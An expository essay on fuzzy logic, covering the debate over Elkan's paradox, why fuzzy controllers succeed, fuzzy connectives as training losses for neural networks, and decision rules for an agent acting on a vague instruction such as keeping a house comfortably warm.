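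None of this proved that fuzzy controllers were better than the alternatives. *What's All This Fuzzy Logic Stuff, Anyhow?*, a sceptical engineer's column in Electronic Design, says that a fuzzy power controller might beat an ageing standard chip, but that plenty of other modern controllers would too. The column concedes one advantage, which is that a fuzzy controller may work on a system nobody knows how to control, and engineers can then watch it and learn how to build something better.

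### The search for fuzzy expert systems

Elkan noticed that most theoretical papers on fuzzy logic were about representing and reasoning with knowledge, while almost all the successful products were controllers. If fuzzy logic were a good way to reason about vague or uncertain matters, one would expect to find it in expert systems, programs that apply a large body of explicit knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis, scheduling or design.

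Elkan therefore searched two databases of technical literature, which held over 1.3 million items from 1988 onwards, and judged the papers by their abstracts. He found no report of a deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. Every deployed system described at a 1992 conference on fuzzy systems was a controller. Of the 16 deployed systems described at a 1993 conference on applications of AI, three used fuzzy logic in some way. These three assigned their input observations degrees of membership in fuzzy sets but reasoned by other methods.

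Several critics offered counterexamples, most often Cadiag-2, a medical diagnosis program developed in Vienna. The University of Edinburgh's teaching note also says that the search missed it. In the rejoinder, Elkan checked their examples one by one and found that Cadiag-2 was still in clinical trials. Published descriptions called others a "development environment", a "shell" or "under development", and a program for choosing oil recovery methods ran on software that wasn't based on fuzzy logic.

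Nader Vadiee and Mohammad Jamshidi of the University of New Mexico objected that companies kept most real fuzzy expert systems secret. A search of abstracts can't rule that out, but companies also had commercial reasons to keep controllers secret, and plenty of those appeared in print. The search is decent evidence that fuzzy expert systems were rare in 1993, though it doesn't show why.

### Five shared features

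Elkan argued that almost all fuzzy controllers in use shared five features, and that the first four made them easy to tune, which explained their success.

| Feature | How it helps with tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20 | There is little to change |
| No rule uses another rule's conclusion | A change to one rule has limited side effects |
| Rules link sensor readings directly to settings, without a model of causes | The path from a change to its result is short |
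| People or learning algorithms adjust the numbers repeatedly, in small steps | Many trials show whether each small change helped |
| Fuzzy operators, usually the minimum and maximum | None, in Elkan's view |

Tuning is generally hard because someone who knows only how well a whole system performed has to work out which part to change. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It may be hopeless in a program with thousands of rules that feed into one another, but it is easy in the heating controller. If the house gets too hot on evenings when the temperature drops quickly, the first rule is probably the cause, and the owner can try 90% instead of 100%.

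Tuning can also hide a poor choice of operators. With the product in place of the minimum, the three rules apply to degrees 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, and the heater runs at 60% instead of 64%. With the Łukasiewicz rule it runs at about 57%. A designer who preferred 64% could keep the product and raise "medium power" from 50% to about 63%. This would restore the setting only for these sensor readings, but a few more adjustments would deal with others, and a customer would not be able to tell which logic the heater used.

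Elkan's 1993 theorem, that a version of fuzzy logic collapses to two truth values, also causes no problems for the controller, because it never chains its conclusions and nobody rewrites its rules with classical equivalences. Elkan concluded that other rule-based methods with adjustable numbers would have worked equally well, and mentioned one that had already controlled a simulated spacecraft.

### What the fuzzy sets contributed

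Hamid Berenji of NASA accepted that having few rules made the controllers easier to tune, but said that Elkan had missed why so few were enough. Each fuzzy word covers a wide range of readings, and neighbouring words overlap, so the controller can blend the outputs of their rules. Suppose heater power should fall steadily from 100% at 16 °C to 0% at 20 °C. Two fuzzy rules, "if cold, full power" and "if comfortably warm, off", give exactly that line. With sharp categories, the designer would need ten rules to stay within five percentage points of it.

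This interpolation is an advantage over sharp rules, but it is less clearly an advantage of fuzzy logic, because storing the two end points in a table and drawing a straight line between them gives the same answer. Elkan granted that interpolation was an important strength of fuzzy control, but pointed out that it works only between neighbouring cases. He also doubted that it could cut the knowledge needed for a complicated task to less than a tenth of what other methods need.

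Mamdani explained the advantage over PID control in a similar way. Changing one number in a PID controller changes its behaviour everywhere, while changing one fuzzy rule affects only the situations that rule covers. Interpolation keeps the boundaries between those situations smooth. But Mamdani thought it was a mistake to look for a paradox. He argued that the success of fuzzy controllers doesn't show that fuzzy logic is philosophically correct, just as the success of electronic logic circuits doesn't show that George Boole was right about the laws of thought. An application isn't a controlled experiment, partly because engineers add whatever else it needs. Mamdani's example was defuzzification, which doesn't fit well with the original theory. Elkan agreed.

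In replying to Elkan, Zadeh distinguished the narrow and wide senses of "fuzzy logic". Zadeh agreed that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, the many-valued logic, plays a very minor role in fuzzy control. Zadeh credited most of the success to a technique from the wide sense, which describes a curve by a few overlapping patches, using rules such as "if X is small then Y is small, and if X is medium then Y is large". People who park cars or fill baths seem to rely on rules like these, and would find it very hard to write down an equation instead.

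The two positions are closer than their tone suggests. Elkan also listed rules with adjustable numbers among the things that mattered, and said these numbers let a controller deal smoothly with a continuous world. In the heating controller, the membership functions keep the power from jumping, whereas replacing the minimum changes it by a few points. If membership functions count as fuzzy logic, then fuzzy logic helped a good deal. But the controller still gives no support to the part logicians had objected to, the fuzzy rules for compound sentences.

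#### MYCIN with its numbers coarsened

B. Chandrasekaran, who ran an AI laboratory at Ohio State University, thought Elkan had described a problem that affected most of AI. When a program does well, its designers tend to credit the mechanism they care about, even if something else caused the success.

The best example of a system whose exact numbers hardly mattered is MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections. It attached a number called a certainty factor to each conclusion, and researchers argued at length about whether those factors were better than probabilities or fuzzy degrees. Greg Cooper and William Clancey then made the factors in MYCIN's rules much coarser, and the program did just as well on the same cases. The rules contained so much medical knowledge that right answers still scored far higher than wrong ones.

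This experiment is relevant to fuzzy logic because, according to *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, MYCIN's designers didn't start from fuzzy set theory but their methods turned out to resemble it closely. The experiment also differs from most of the evidence on either side of the dispute because the experimenters changed the suspected mechanism and checked whether performance suffered. Anyone could run the same test on a fuzzy controller by replacing its operators and retuning it. Elkan argued that such a test would succeed, but didn't report having run one.

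Chandrasekaran's argument applies to fuzzy logic's rivals too. A successful program that uses probabilities doesn't prove that it needed them.

### The watermelon

Elkan blamed the shortage of fuzzy expert systems on operators whose results don't depend on what the sentences are about. Suppose a program defines a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside. The evidence that a certain melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum rule gives "it is a watermelon" a strength of 0.5. But the two features usually go together, so evidence for one should also support the other, and the result should be higher than 0.5.

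Dubois, Prade and Smets answered that probability wouldn't give Elkan this result either, since "red inside and green outside" can't be more probable than "red inside". That is correct, but probability can still account for the intuition. Suppose half the melons in a shop are red inside, and that 80% of those and 20% of the rest are green outside. A customer who sees a green melon should raise the probability that it is red inside from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. This change comes before anyone applies a rule for "and". The strengths in Elkan's example can't change in this way, because they don't record that the two features are connected.

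Ronald Yager of Iona College replied to Elkan with a new operator, the uninorm, which has a neutral value, say 0.5. Two strengths above this value reinforce each other upwards, two below it reinforce each other downwards, and combining any strength with the neutral value leaves it unchanged. One such operator combines *x* and *y* into *xy*/(*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)). It turns 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.78 and gives the watermelon 0.8.

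Yager's operator gives a sensible answer, but only a designer who already knows that the two clues support each other would choose it. This concedes much of Elkan's argument that no single operator suits every subject. Chandrasekaran's group had reached the same conclusion in medicine. How doctors combined an enzyme level with bilirubin to judge liver disease did not predict how they combined the same enzyme level with cholesterol to judge heart disease. The group wrote separate combination rules for each case, and took any chain of more than two or three steps as a sign that they had misunderstood the expert.

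The numbers in the watermelon example are also strengths of evidence, not degrees of truth, as Elkan said explicitly. A ripe watermelon isn't a borderline case of "red inside". The example is therefore a good argument against using fuzzy operators for evidence, but it has little bearing on whether they suit vague words.

Serchuk later raised a different objection to the argument, calling the distinction between controllers and expert systems unfounded. Without that distinction, there is no reason to accept fuzzy logic in one and reject it in the other. The distinction is blurred, since a heating controller that remembers last night's temperatures, or first applies rules to determine whether anyone is at home, is closer to an expert system. But a blurred distinction can still have clear cases on each side, as "warm" does, and Zadeh made much the same distinction. A controller mostly has to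 handle imprecise words, while an expert system must also handle missing information.

### What happened when the systems grew

Elkan predicted that the technical difficulties of fuzzy logic would begin to matter as fuzzy controllers grew larger and their rules began to depend on one another. Berenji answered that larger controllers already existed. Sugeno's group had built a layered controller for a helicopter, and a mobile robot at SRI International used several levels of rules to decide which goals mattered before blending the outputs of the remaining rules. Elkan replied that the layers came from ordinary robotics, which had also found ways to blend actions without fuzzy logic.

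The most predictable difficulty was the number of rules. If each sensor reading is described by one of five words and the designer writes a rule for every combination, two readings need 25 rules, four need 625 and ten need nearly ten million. George Klir and Bo Yuan had pointed out that fuzzy controllers can approximate any continuous control function as closely as one likes. Elkan replied that polynomials and neural networks can too, and that the number of fuzzy rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Arranging the rules in layers helps, because nine tables that each combine two values could handle ten readings with 225 rules. But this works only if the task can be split into such steps, and the later tables then depend on the conclusions of earlier ones.

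Fuzzy control is still a routine technique in 2026. Engineers can learn it from standard textbooks and design controllers with standard software, often letting a learning algorithm adjust the membership functions, and shops still sell "neuro fuzzy" rice cookers. Zadeh was too optimistic in 1994 when he predicted that control engineers would soon need to know it and that it would become a key part of knowledge engineering. The most capable general reasoning systems are now large neural networks, which learn from data instead of using fuzzy rules written by people.

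Elkan was therefore right that fuzzy rules wouldn't scale to general reasoning, but this doesn't confirm his explanation. Expert systems that used certainty factors or plain true-or-false rules also declined, largely because people had to write and maintain all the rules by hand. The exponential growth in the number of rules would be just as bad in a logic that kept the law of excluded middle. There is little sign that fuzzy controllers had problems because of the equivalences that fuzzy logic gives up.

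### Fuzzy rules as a way to train neural networks

The rules for "and", "or" and "if" matter much more in a newer use of fuzzy logic, training neural networks. These networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures the network's error, and the training program calculates how the loss would change if each output were slightly higher or lower, then adjusts the network to reduce it. An ordinary logical rule is either satisfied or broken, so it gives the program no slope to follow. Fuzzy connectives provide a slope by letting the rule be satisfied to a degree that changes with the outputs.

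Suppose a network labels photographs, and its designers want its outputs to satisfy the rule "if it shows a cat, it shows an animal". For one photograph, the network gives "cat" 0.9 and "animal" 0.6. Under the Łukasiewicz "if", the rule is true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7, so the loss can be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Raising "animal" or lowering "cat" reduces the loss. Calculating this loss doesn't require a human label, so the network can learn from unlabelled photographs.

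The choice of t-norm now makes a large difference, especially if the loss joins many requirements with "and", such as 100 requirements each true to degree 0.9.

| Rule for "and" | What the training program can learn from |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Only the least true requirement, while the other 99 have no effect |
| Łukasiewicz | Nothing, because the total is 0 until the average degree exceeds 0.99 |
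| Product | Every requirement, but each has a slope of only about 0.00003 |
| Logarithm of the product | Every requirement, each with a slope of about 1.1 |

Taking the logarithm fixes the gradient because it turns the product into a sum. The conditionals also cause problems. Training with the "if" that goes with the minimum can raise the degree of "animal" but never lower the degree of "cat". The "if" that goes with the product divides by the degree of "cat", so the slope can become enormous for photographs that almost certainly don't show a cat.

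A common alternative reads "if A then B" as "not (A and not B)" and computes "and" by multiplying, which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 for the photograph. This has a less obvious fault, which is that across a large collection the rule mostly trains the network to lower its values for "cat", because most photographs don't show cats. If "cat" has 0.1 and "animal" has 0.2, for example, the slope for lowering "cat" is 0.8, and the slope for raising "animal" is only 0.1.

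The network's 0.9 is normally its confidence that the photograph shows a cat, and the cat isn't a borderline case. This suggests using probability instead. The training program can treat the outputs as independent probabilities, calculate the probability that the whole rule holds, and use its negative logarithm as the loss. For the cat rule the probability is also 0.64, because each simple sentence occurs only once. The two methods differ when a simple sentence is repeated. "It shows a cat or it does not" always has probability 1, so training on it doesn't change the network. If "cat" has 0.6, the fuzzy product rules give the sentence only 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, and training can raise that by making the network more confident that the photograph shows a cat, although the sentence contains no information about whether it does.

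The probabilistic loss also stays the same when a rule is rewritten in a classically equivalent form, whereas a fuzzy loss may change. But the probabilistic loss takes more computation, because each extra simple sentence can double the number of combinations in an exact calculation, while a fuzzy loss needs one pass through the formula. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since the rule about cats and animals exists because the two labels are connected.

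Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen compared many fuzzy operators for this purpose in 2022, both in theory and in experiments with partly labelled data. They found that many of the best-known operators were highly unsuitable for learning. The largest improvements came from combining operators that don't normally belong together, and these combinations no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic.

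## How an agent could act on a vague goal

Fuzzy controllers turn vague words into heater settings using rules that their designers set in advance. A system told only to "keep the house comfortably warm without using much power" has to choose the settings itself. It needs a decision rule to do this, and different accounts of vagueness lead to different decision rules.

Suppose the system has four possible settings for a winter evening. To keep the arithmetic simple, let "comfortably warm" rise this time from degree 0 at 16 °C to degree 1 at 21 °C, so a house at *T* °C is comfortably warm to degree (*T* − 16)/5. "Power use is low" falls from degree 1 at 4 kWh to degree 0 at 14 kWh, so it is true to degree (14 − *P*)/10 for an evening that uses *P* kWh. The last three columns combine the two degrees using the three main t-norms, the rules for "and".

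| Setting | Temperature | Electricity | Warm | Low power | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 °C | 4 kWh | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| B | 19 °C | 8 kWh | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| C | 21 °C | 13 kWh | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| D | 18 °C | 6 kWh | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.2 |

All four settings are borderline cases of obeying the instruction, so the system can't simply look for one that clearly obeys it.

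### The highest minimum

Zadeh and the mathematician Richard Bellman developed the first well-known rule for such choices. *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (Bellman and Zadeh, 1970) covers decisions whose goals or constraints have no sharp boundaries, such as the requirement that a cost "should not be substantially higher than" some amount.

In ordinary optimisation, a constraint excludes some options and a goal ranks the rest. If the homeowner sets a limit of 8 kWh and asks for as much warmth as possible, the system chooses B. If she sets a limit of 7.9 kWh, it has to drop to 18 °C. Bellman and Zadeh avoid this jump by treating goals and constraints alike, as fuzzy sets of options. An option's overall score is its lowest degree of membership in any of these sets, and the best option is the one with the highest score, which here is B with 0.6.

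The rule has an obvious fault. It scores A and D equally, at 0.4, even though both keep the house at 18 °C and A uses 2 kWh less. The saving doesn't affect the minimum because warmth is the lower score for both settings.

It also treats 0.6 for warmth and 0.6 for low power as equally good, although the two scales are unrelated. If the designer squared the degrees for low power to reflect a stricter standard, B's minimum would fall to 0.36 and A would rank above B.

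The product separates A from D, but it also ranks A above B, by 0.40 to 0.36. The Łukasiewicz rule favours A over B by a wider margin. In a fuzzy controller, a designer can compensate for a poor choice of operator by adjusting other numbers until the output looks right. Here nobody knows yet which output is right, so the designer needs a reason to prefer one operator.

### What each operator assumes about thresholds

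One way to find a reason is to read each degree as the share of acceptable thresholds that an option meets. If the threshold for "comfortably warm" could be anywhere from 16 °C to 21 °C, B's 19 °C meets 60% of the acceptable thresholds. If the threshold for low power could be anywhere from 4 to 14 kWh, B's 8 kWh also meets 60% of them. B obeys the whole instruction on a given reading if it meets both thresholds, so the share of readings on which it obeys depends on how the temperature thresholds are paired with the power thresholds.

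If the line and the limit are independent, so that every pairing of them is equally acceptable, B passes on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the readings.

Suppose instead that people who are strict about one word are equally strict about the other. Let *s* measure strictness from 0 to 1, with the warmth line at 16 + 5*s* °C and the power limit at 14 − 10*s* kWh. B meets both if *s* is at most 0.6, so it passes on 60% of the readings. The result is the minimum, as it was when the voting guests differed only in how sceptical they were.

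The standards could also be opposed, so that someone who demands more warmth also allows more power. The warmth line is still at 16 + 5*s*, but the power limit is now 4 + 10*s*. B meets the warmth line if *s* is at most 0.6 and the power limit if *s* is at least 0.4, so it passes on only 20% of the readings. In general, for degrees *w* and *l*, an option passes when *s* is between 1 − *l* and *w*. The length of this range is *w* + *l* − 1, or 0 if that is negative, which is the Łukasiewicz rule.

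As with the guests' votes, the minimum and the Łukasiewicz value are the two extremes. A scores 0.4 however the lines and limits are paired, because every acceptable limit allows 4 kWh. B is therefore the better choice only if it passes on more than 40% of the readings. The minimum suits a homeowner who is consistently fussy or consistently relaxed about words. But "without using much power" could easily mean "without using much more than comfort requires", in which case the standards are opposed and A is the better choice.

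Someone who treats vagueness as uncertainty can interpret the same numbers as probabilities and choose the setting most likely to satisfy the instruction. Hartry Field's account offers no such guidance, because it allows no confidence in a claim known to be borderline.

The thresholds also explain the tie between A and D under the minimum. When people are strict or lenient about both words together, anyone lenient enough to count 18 °C as comfortably warm allows at least 10 kWh, so both settings pass. The tie is correct if the question is which setting satisfies the goal on more readings. But each reading is all or nothing, so a setting gets no credit for using less power than the limit or for a near miss. With independent thresholds, all four settings fail on 44% of the readings, and the system cannot tell which of those failures is least bad.

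### Several acceptable goals at once

The homeowner probably cares about how warm the house is and how large the bill is, not only whether each one passes, so her instruction also leaves open how much electricity an extra degree is worth. If it is worth 1 kWh, the system shouldn't use 4 kWh more to go from A to B, but if it is worth 5 kWh, it should.

This kind of vagueness affects comparisons as well as adjectives like "warm" and "good". Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, gives the example of "hairier than". If both the number of hairs and their distribution count, it can be vague how to weigh one against the other, and so vague which of two heads is hairier. "Better than" can be vague for the same reason.

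Suppose any rate from 1 to 5 kWh per degree is an acceptable reading of the instruction. Each rate gives a precise goal, or utility function, that scores every option. The table shows how much better or worse each setting is than A, in kWh. At the lowest rate, for example, B uses 4 kWh more than A to provide one extra degree worth 1 kWh, a net loss of 3 kWh.

| Setting | 1 kWh per degree | 3 kWh per degree | 5 kWh per degree |
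|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A supervaluationist counts a comparison as true if it is true on every acceptable goal. "A is better than D" passes this test, so the system can discard D. "C is better than A" is true at 5 kWh and false at 1 kWh, so it is neither true nor false overall. Comparisons between A and B, and between B and C, are also neither true nor false overall.

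The system's preferences are therefore incomplete. It prefers neither A nor C, but it isn't indifferent between them either. If it were indifferent, a small improvement to either option would make the system prefer that option. Yet A is D with a saving of 2 kWh, and C is unranked against both, because D is better than C at 1 kWh per degree and C is better than A at 5 kWh per degree.

Philosophers find the same pattern in hard moral choices. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) discusses a person who must give a bag of goods to either an arts charity or a charity for homeless people, and can't say how the two kinds of good compare. If the person were only unsure which was better, and the expected values were equal, an extra penny for one charity would decide it. Ruth Chang pointed out that in hard choices like this one, the extra penny doesn't settle the matter. John Broome thinks vagueness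 explains this, but Chang doesn't. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams sides with Broome, and argues that choices involving indeterminacy show the features Chang identified even when no values conflict.

Incomplete rankings also help with a kind of argument that resembles the sorites. Compared with a short, ecstatic pleasure, one that is twice as long and very slightly less intense seems better, and one twice as long again and slightly less intense seems better still. After enough steps, we reach an extremely long pleasure that is barely noticeable. If each step is an improvement, the last pleasure must be better than the first, which many people find absurd. Some philosophers conclude that "better than" doesn't always carry over from step to step. Thomas replies that it does, but that it may be vague. On a supervaluationist treatment, each way of making "better" precise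 has some step that isn't an improvement, but no single step fails on all of them. An agent that accepts every trade that looks like an improvement could follow such a series to the end, while one that requires a trade to be better on every acceptable goal would stop before then.

### Choosing among what is left

Discarding D still leaves three settings, but the house can only be at one temperature. Different rules for choosing among them lead to different settings.

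| Rule | Setting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any setting that no other beats on every goal | A, B or C | A series of allowed choices can end badly |
| Any setting that is best on at least one goal | A or C | It may exclude a sensible compromise |
| The best worst case | A or C, depending on the zero point | The zero point is arbitrary |
| The smallest worst regret | B | The winner can depend on an option nobody takes |
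| The best average over the goals | A and C tie | Somebody has to choose the weights |
| Ask the homeowner | Whichever she prefers | It takes her time, and she may have no answer |

The first two rules give different results for B. No single setting beats B at every rate, but B is never the best, because A beats it below 4 kWh per degree and C beats it above 2.5.

The worst-case rule suits a cautious agent, but using it requires a way to compare scores between goals. If we score each setting by the value of its warmth above 16 °C, minus the electricity it uses, A's worst score is −2, B's is −5 and C's is −8, so the rule picks A. If we instead subtract both the electricity and the value of the warmth missing below 21 °C, the worst scores are −19, −18 and −13, so the rule picks C. At every rate, the two methods give the same difference in score between any two settings. They differ only in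 where they put zero, which the homeowner's instruction doesn't specify.

Regret doesn't depend on a zero point, because it compares each setting with the best one at the same rate. A is 6 kWh worse than C at the highest rate, and C is 6 kWh worse than A at the lowest. B is never more than 5 kWh worse than the best setting, so it has the smallest maximum regret. But if C becomes unavailable, A's maximum regret falls to 1 kWh and B's to 3 kWh, so a system that minimizes maximum regret should switch from B to A. The switch makes the house a degree cooler, which is strange because the system wasn't going to use C.

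Averaging is the most familiar method. If every rate from 1 to 5 has equal weight, the average rate is 3 kWh per degree, and A and C tie. Slightly more weight on the higher rates might raise the average to 3.1, which would put C ahead by 0.3 kWh. The house would then be three degrees warmer because of a difference nobody could justify. Iacona and Iaquinto let the weights of precisifications vary with the context, so an evening with guests could put more weight on the higher rates. That is sensible, but it doesn't determine the weights within a context. The scores in the first table are also averages. If each reading of the two thresholds counts as a goal worth 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a setting's average is the share of readings on which it passes. Anyone who chooses the highest minimum has therefore chosen weights too, perhaps without noticing.

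Asking looks like the safest rule, and in this case one question would be enough. If the homeowner would accept an extra 9 kWh for three more degrees, the system should choose C, and otherwise A. An agent that treats vagueness as uncertainty can calculate what the answer is worth. If all rates are equally likely, then without asking it would gain nothing on average by choosing C over A. If it asks, half the time it learns that the rate is above 3, and C is then better by 3 kWh on average. The answer is therefore worth 1.5 kWh an evening, and the agent should ask unless the question bothers her more than that.

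The calculation depends on her already having a rate to report. If she has never settled on one, she will be choosing it as she answers, and her choice may depend on how the system words the question. It is still reasonable to ask, since she is entitled to decide what happens in her own house. But an agent can't ask about everything, and sometimes it has to act while she is asleep.

### When the facts run out

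*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) is the most detailed study of how to act without asking. It starts with an example adapted from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. The machine changes people so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha, even though everyone knows exactly what the machine will do. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him a deal in which Omega will receive thousands of dollars if Alpha pays about a hundred now, which he would otherwise spend on a last party.

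| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

There is no chance involved here, and Alpha has nothing to find out. If the machine instead gave him a 50% chance of survival, he could average each row. Investing would come to 0 and refusing to −40, so he should invest.

Williams uses a supervaluationist framework with a set of "sharpenings", each of which settles whether Alpha is Omega and gives Alpha precise beliefs and values. Under a rule that Brian Weatherson named Caprice, Alpha may do whatever is best on at least one sharpening, so he may invest or refuse. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, which requires Alpha to pick arbitrarily, with the chance of each act matching the share of sharpenings on which that act is best. The paper develops a theory on which being this inconstant would be rational, so that others can judge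 the results, but it doesn't try to prove that people ought to be so.

The first difficulty is that Caprice can lead to a sure loss. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half the money back if he cancels the deal. If Alpha isn't Omega, he gains money and loses nothing by accepting, so Caprice allows it. He ends up with a mediocre party and no riches for Omega, which is worse than if he had refused to invest, whoever Omega is. The heating system can make the same mistake. It may switch from A to C, because C is best at some rates, and later from C to D if A is no longer on offer, because D is better than C at some rates. It then has a setting that is worse than A at every rate.

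Williams's remedy is to keep a record of which sharpenings haven't been ruled out. Whenever Alpha acts, he removes the sharpenings on which that act was wrong, and each later act must be best on at least one of those that remain. By investing, he removes the sharpenings on which he isn't Omega, so he can't accept the buyback. A heating system that has chosen C over A would remove every rate below 3 kWh per degree. C is better than D at all the remaining rates, so the system stays at C.

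The same record predicts how people might behave in a sorites series. Imagine 99 borderline patches between red and orange, with 100 possible cut-offs. Someone who has already called 90 of them red has ruled out 90 cut-offs and has a 9 in 10 chance of calling the next one red, although she would probably have called it orange if she had seen it first. This matches the pressure people feel to keep giving the same answer. Williams admits that it fits less well with the fact that people who finally say "not red" often go back and withdraw their last few answers.

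#### Paying to avoid a free gift

Adam Elga found a harder problem. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit, to wait five minutes and then make the same choice. Alpha knows that he will then choose at random. If he is Omega, waiting is therefore worth (100 + 10)/2 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 he gets by investing now. If he isn't Omega, waiting is worth −94, which is less than the −90 he gets by refusing now. Waiting isn't the best option on either sharpening, so the theory forbids him to accept the money, even though waiting seems to lose him nothing.

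Williams considers that result unacceptable and defends two ways to avoid it. Alpha could judge whole plans instead of single acts, since "wait, then invest" and "wait, then refuse" each beat acting at once. This works, but it explains an ordinary choice by appeal to plans for every contingency, which no real person could make. In the other solution, which attracts Williams more, Alpha makes up his mind by acting. On each sharpening, he assumes that he will later do what is rational by its standards, which makes waiting worth 101 or −89. When he acts, he comes to believe that he is Omega, or that he isn't, only because he had to choose, and it is hard to see why an arbitrary choice should entitle anyone to a new belief.

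In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory and defends the view that no basic rule of rationality links what a person does at different times. On that view, what Alpha should do now can't depend on a record of his earlier acts unless those acts have changed his present state. A heating system that lost its log in a power cut would face the same settings as before. If it could now move from C to D, the record served only to avoid losses. Williams's idea of making up one's mind partly answers the objection, because the earlier choice then survives as a present belief.

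Tossing a coin is forbidden even if waiting is allowed. If Alpha can let a coin decide and earn the same few dollars, the values are again 56 and −94, but no later choice can improve them. Williams accepts that this prediction is striking but sees no argument that it is wrong. It is a problem, though, for an agent that ought to ask for guidance. Suppose the heating system thinks the homeowner is equally likely to answer "A" or "C". At 5 kWh per degree, asking is worth 3 on average, while choosing C at once is worth 6. At 1 kWh per degree, asking is worth −3 and choosing A is worth 0. No rate makes asking the best option, so Caprice forbids it. A designer who wants the system to ask has to define every acceptable goal so that the homeowner's choice of a setting itself makes that setting better.

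#### No room for compromise

Williams considers a patient on the border between life and death. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if they are dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment is best in neither case. A doctor who was merely unsure whether the patient was alive might reasonably choose it as a hedge, but Williams concludes that the theory rules it out if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive.

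B is in the same position as the mediocre treatment. Bellman and Zadeh's method would set the house to 19 °C, while Caprice allows only 18 °C or 21 °C. Most homeowners would surely find 19 °C a reasonable reading of the instruction, but the list of goals is as much at fault as Caprice for excluding it. In the table, every extra degree is worth the same. If the first degree above 18 °C is worth 5 kWh and the next two are worth 2 kWh each, B is 1 kWh better than both A and C. B is also the only setting that meets both requirements if "comfortably warm" starts at 18.5 °C and the limit for low power is 10 kWh. Caprice excludes a middle option only if no acceptable goal favours it, so a designer who leaves out the natural goals will get an agent that chooses extremes.

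#### Counting blue things

The account of vagueness matters even to an agent with a simple goal. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines a bowerbird that wants as many blue objects as possible. It can have either one clearly blue object or two borderline blue ones.

| Account of borderline cases | How many of the two borderline objects count | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | The clearly blue object |
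| Both true and false | 2 | The two borderline objects |
| Blue to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | The two borderline objects |
| Blue to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | The clearly blue object |

The table counts the objects for which "this is blue" is true, or adds up the degrees to which it is true. If the bird's goal is instead "the number of blue objects", then on either of the first two accounts it may be indeterminate how well the bird has done. In classical logic, counting the blue objects and counting the objects for which "this is blue" is true are equivalent, so nobody has to choose between them.

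Williams then considers someone who has promised to bring the bird something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Clearly they should bring the spoon. Someone who thinks borderline sentences are neither true nor false has to permit any act unless it is true that the act is wrong, or there will sometimes be nothing permissible to do. This permits the fork as well, because it isn't true that bringing the fork is wrong. The view that borderline sentences are both true and false also permits the fork, because it is true (as well as false) that bringing it is permissible. Degrees of truth easily give the right answer, since it is truer that bringing the spoon is permissible. This is a point in favour of degrees, though a supervaluationist could also recommend the spoon by requiring an act to be best on some sharpening and breaking ties in favour of acts that are best on more of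 them.

### Wanting something vague for its own sake

So far the heating system has used the words "comfortably warm" as a guide to what the homeowner wants. But should anyone want something vague for its own sake? If the temperature, the bill and everything else about the house are fixed, does it matter whether the house counts as comfortably warm?

The philosopher Andrew Bacon thinks that if two situations are the same in every precise respect, it is irrational to prefer one because a vague word applies in it. In *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, Spencer (2022) agrees about some cases but disagrees about others.

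The example of pain supports Bacon's view. Suppose a sensation is painful to an exact degree that makes it a borderline case of "pain". Someone might hope that it isn't more painful than that, but it would be bizarre to accept the degree as settled and still hope that the sensation falls just short of being a pain. That would mean hoping that the threshold for "pain" is high, and the threshold makes no difference to how anything feels. Spencer thinks friendship and beauty work the same way. If everything about a relationship and the world around it is held fixed, there seems little point in also wanting the relationship to count as a friendship.

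Spencer's main counterexample, taken from Miriam Schoenfield, is Darryl, a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. It is permissible for him to look away for a second but not for five minutes, and 30 seconds is a borderline case. Suppose he looks at his phone for 30 seconds and knows every precise fact about what happened, including exactly how negligent it was. He could still worry that he wronged his daughter, and we would think less of him if he didn't care. Spencer's other example is truth. If someone's belief is borderline true, it doesn't seem eccentric for her to hope that it is true rather than false, since the purpose of a belief is to be true.

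The argument about Darryl depends partly on classical logic, which Spencer assumes throughout. If every borderline case falls on one side or the other of a line, Darryl has something to worry about. Someone who thinks there is no line can say that his worry shows good character but that there is nothing for him to worry about, much as Field says that nobody could sensibly worry about having just crossed the line into old age. Spencer would reply that Darryl's worry doesn't strike us as confused, whereas the worry about pain does, even if there is a line. That difference needs an explanation, and Bacon's theory doesn't provide one.

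"Comfortably warm" seems to be like the case of pain. Once the homeowner knows that the house is at 18.4 °C and how it feels, she has no reason to hope that 18.4 °C counts as comfortably warm. A designer can therefore replace the phrase with a preference for warmth without losing anything the homeowner cares about. Replacing "don't mistreat the children" with a scale of negligence would be riskier, because parents seem to care about whether something counts as mistreatment as well as how negligent it is.

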